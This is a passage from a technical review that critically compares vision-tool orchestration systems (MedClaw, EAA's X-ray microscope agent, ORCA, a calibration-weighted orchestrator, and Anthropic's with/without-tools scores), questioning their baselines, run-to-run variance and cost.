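| No advice to look next to the event | 2.51 |

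MedClaw's performance depends heavily on the orchestrator. With DeepSeek-V3 as the orchestrator, MedClaw keeps only about 0.1 of its lead over Gemini alone and performs worse than Opus alone.

The three small video models scored between 1.54 and 2.06 alone and improved by 0.5 to 1.0 points in MedClaw. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the system helps many different models, but the three ended within 0.04 points of one another, so much of the final score probably came from Opus and GPT-5.5. All three versions also scored below Opus alone.

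Removing the advice to look next to an event had the largest effect, but the result is hard to interpret. If that advice affected only the 109 temporal questions, their average must have fallen by 0.9 points to 1.77, which would be well below the 2.18 that Gemini scored without an orchestrator. Either the change also affected perception questions, or scores vary a lot between runs. Fan and colleagues don't break this result down by question type or report any repeated runs. General hand-written advice gave a score of 2.77, so most of the benefit doesn't require MedClaw to discover its own skills.

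### What a complete record of calls adds

Opus can't see the video, so any detail it gives about a particular operation must come from a tool result, background knowledge or a guess. If it names an instrument, a surgeon can search the trajectory for the call that reported the instrument and then check that stretch of video. The trajectory also helps show whether a mistake came from the call, the tool's result or the orchestrator's reasoning. When an orchestrator can see the image, as in VipAct, its answer may be based on its own view rather than the tool results.

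The record contains everything the orchestrator received, but it can't show which parts changed the answer. Opus might have reached the same answer from surgical knowledge alone. Fan and colleagues removed questions that a text-only DeepSeek model could answer without the video, but they didn't test Opus that way. The replacement test that Wang and colleagues ran on crops would be easy to apply here, because every observation is text.

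The design may also reduce accuracy, since hiding the image lowered VipAct's by nine points. Fan and colleagues didn't test an orchestrator that sees the video. They also don't report token use or time, although MedClaw uses several models and processes parts of the video repeatedly, while each baseline processes it once.

### EAA: a live X-ray microscope

*EAA* (Experiment Automation Agents; Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) connects GPT-5 to an X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source, a research facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. GPT-5 calls tools that move the sample, adjust the optics and take images. Ordinary code measures and aligns the images, so EAA has no vision expert models either.

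In the first demonstration, GPT-5 focused the microscope. It moved the lens in steps of 2 mm and scanned across a thin line each time to find the position where the line appeared narrowest. When the line widened again, GPT-5 searched the last interval in smaller steps, and it chose a position after trying eight. Each move shifted the picture sideways, so a program measured the shift after every image and sent the measurement to GPT-5, which used it to place the next scan across the same line.

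In the second, GPT-5 searched a sample for a star-shaped pattern described in words. Part of the star appeared in the sixth image, and GPT-5 stopped at the eighth with the star roughly centred. Du and colleagues point out that the star's centre was already visible in the seventh image, where a person could have read its coordinates from the axes and centred it exactly in one move. In the third, a user pasted in a screenshot of one feature, and GPT-5 found that feature in a wider image and scanned the right place.

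Each of these is a single demonstration, so there is no success rate. The usual baseline, a model without tools, can't be used here because it can't move a microscope. A trained operator or a conventional autofocus program would be the natural comparison, but Du and colleagues didn't time either.

They did run two small tests with ten trials per model. In the first, a model had to request four images in a square grid from a dummy tool. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each made all 40 expected calls, and GPT-4o was by far the fastest. Ten perfect trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26% per task.

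The second test measured how accurately a model could read a marker's coordinates from the axes of an image, without tools. GPT-5 and the two Gemini models were off by about 10 pixels or less on average. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest error, under 5 pixels, but took more than 30 seconds. GPT-4o was off by 32 pixels and Gemma 3, a small open model, by about 43, but both answered more than ten times faster than the reasoning models. All ten trials used the same image, so they show how much a model's answers vary but give little evidence of its accuracy on other images.

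An agent that controls live equipment can also damage an instrument by setting a wrong motor position, whereas a wrong coordinate on BLINK, which uses stored images, only makes one answer wrong. EAA's tools therefore reject values outside a safe range, and users can require a person to approve each call.

### ORCA: scanned documents

*ORCA* (Lassoued, Souibgui and Kessentini, 2026) divides the work of answering a question about a document among several models. GLM-4.5V-9B, a VLM that reasons at length, writes a plan and a first answer. A trained router then chooses from nine agents, each a version of Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned for one kind of content, such as tables, forms or handwriting. The chosen agents work one after another. If their answer differs from the first one, other models question it and may debate it.

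The table compares ORCA with the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B on three stored benchmarks. The first two give partial credit for answers with small spelling differences.

| Version | DocVQA | InfographicVQA | OCRBench-v2 | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 96.1 | 83.1 | 65.4 | 0.3–0.8 |
| ORCA without the specialised agents | 96.3 | 84.1 | 66.0 | n/a |
| ORCA without the plan | 96.5 | 84.9 | 66.1 | n/a |
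| ORCA without questioning, debate or final corrections | 96.7 | 86.9 | 66.3 | 2.9–4.5 |
| Full ORCA | 97.2 | 88.0 | 67.1 | 9.6–13.1 |

The gain is largest on InfographicVQA, where answers often depend on several parts of a busy page. Removing either the plan or the agents loses most of that gain, so the two seem to work better together. Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because the version without the plan still has the fine-tuned agents. A comparison with a single model fine-tuned on the same data would have tested this directly.

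The later checks add about a point on InfographicVQA and roughly triple the time. Small differences here are unreliable, since removing the debate alone gives a score of 87.2 but removing both the debate and the final corrections gives 87.6.

Full ORCA takes roughly 20 times as long as its baseline, so a better comparison may be MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a single model trained to reason before answering. Lassoued and colleagues list it at 88.1 on InfographicVQA, the same as ORCA, and at 95.0 on DocVQA, lower than ORCA.

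They also traced 100 of ORCA's errors to the first stage responsible. A faulty plan caused 43, the router's choice of agents caused 27, and errors passed from one agent to the next caused 18. In the other 12, the checks replaced a right answer with a wrong one. No category covers an agent that misreads the page despite good instructions. That must happen sometimes, so the figures probably overstate the share of errors due to planning and routing.

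### Adjusting trust by measured calibration

An orchestrator could handle conflicting answers better if it knew how reliable each source was. *Agentic AI with Orchestrator-Agent Trust* (Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on photographs of apple leaves. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each classify a leaf as healthy or as having one of three diseases, and give a confidence score and an explanation. The orchestrator, o3-mini, receives their replies but not the photograph, and makes the final choice.

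To measure reliability, the researchers first ran both models on 512 leaves with known diagnoses. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

A model that assigns 90% confidence to its answer for every leaf but gets 60% right has a calibration error of 0.30. GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.293 and Qwen's was 0.453, so Qwen was more overconfident. The orchestrator received these measurements and could have either model re-evaluate its answer using similar leaves and their correct labels.

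The table gives accuracy on 160 stored test images.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Orchestrator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence only | 45.00 | 56.88 | 48.13 |
| Both models fine-tuned, stated confidence only | 95.63 | 98.13 | 97.50 |
| Measured reliability, similar leaves and a second attempt | 73.13 | 87.50 | 85.63 |

Roumeliotis and colleagues emphasise the orchestrator's rise from 48.13% to 85.63%, but it scored below GPT-4o in all three set-ups. Always accepting GPT-4o's answer would therefore have been slightly better and needed less computation. In the last set-up the difference was only three images, which could easily be chance.

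The experiment also can't show that calibration caused the improvement. The system asked for a second attempt on every image, so it never used the measurements to decide which answers to question. Both models improved greatly once they had labelled examples of similar leaves, and a simple vote among those examples might have done well too. Roumeliotis and colleagues don't report how accurate such a vote would be.

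The orchestrator doesn't seem to have followed the measurements closely either. Its final answer differed from GPT-4o's on 36 images but from Qwen's on only 22, so it agreed more often with the less reliable model. It was right on 16 of the 36 images where it overruled GPT-4o. On their second attempts, Qwen changed 22 right answers to wrong ones and GPT-4o changed three.

### Developers' scores with and without image tools

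Developers sometimes test one model with and without tools, which removes the problem of mismatched models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has three such comparisons. Anthropic made these measurements itself, averaging five runs at maximum reasoning effort.

Chartography has 100 questions about specialised charts. In BenchCAD, the model receives pictures of an industrial part and writes a program that reproduces its shape. The score is the overlap between the two shapes, from 0 to 1. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on professional documents, and the score is the share of marking criteria that the answers meet.

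| Model | Chartography, no tools (%) | Chartography, tools (%) | BenchCAD, no tools | BenchCAD, tools | GDP.pdf, no tools (%) | GDP.pdf, tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 | 0.366 | 0.821 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 | 0.376 | 0.675 | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 | 0.437 | 0.843 | 85.4 | 85.1 |

The tools are an image cropper and a container (an isolated computer where the model can run code on the files), and neither is a vision expert model. With code, a model can enlarge part of a chart, find every pixel of a given colour and convert positions into values. On BenchCAD, it can also run its own program, look at the resulting shape and correct mistakes, so part of that gain comes from checking its work.

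On Chartography, tools helped even a strong model considerably and narrowed the gap between the three models from 13 points to about three. Extra reasoning seems to be a poor substitute for tools, since Anthropic found that manipulating images with code could be much more cost-effective than reasoning alone. On GDP.pdf, however, tools made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, though the comparison is slightly flawed because the version without tools received shortened copies of very large files.

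These scores are slightly out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) lists vision among the newer model's improvements, so that model's score without tools may be higher.

This kind of comparison can show how much one model gains from a particular set of tools on a given set of questions. It can't separate the effect of cropping from that of code, or show whether the model used each result. The tool-free score may also understate what the model could do if its developer had trained it to work without tools. Most importantly for orchestration, the gains on charts and industrial parts came without any detector, segmenter or depth estimator. To find out what vision experts add, a developer would need to add them to the same container and compare the model's scores with and without them, keeping code and cropping available in both cases.
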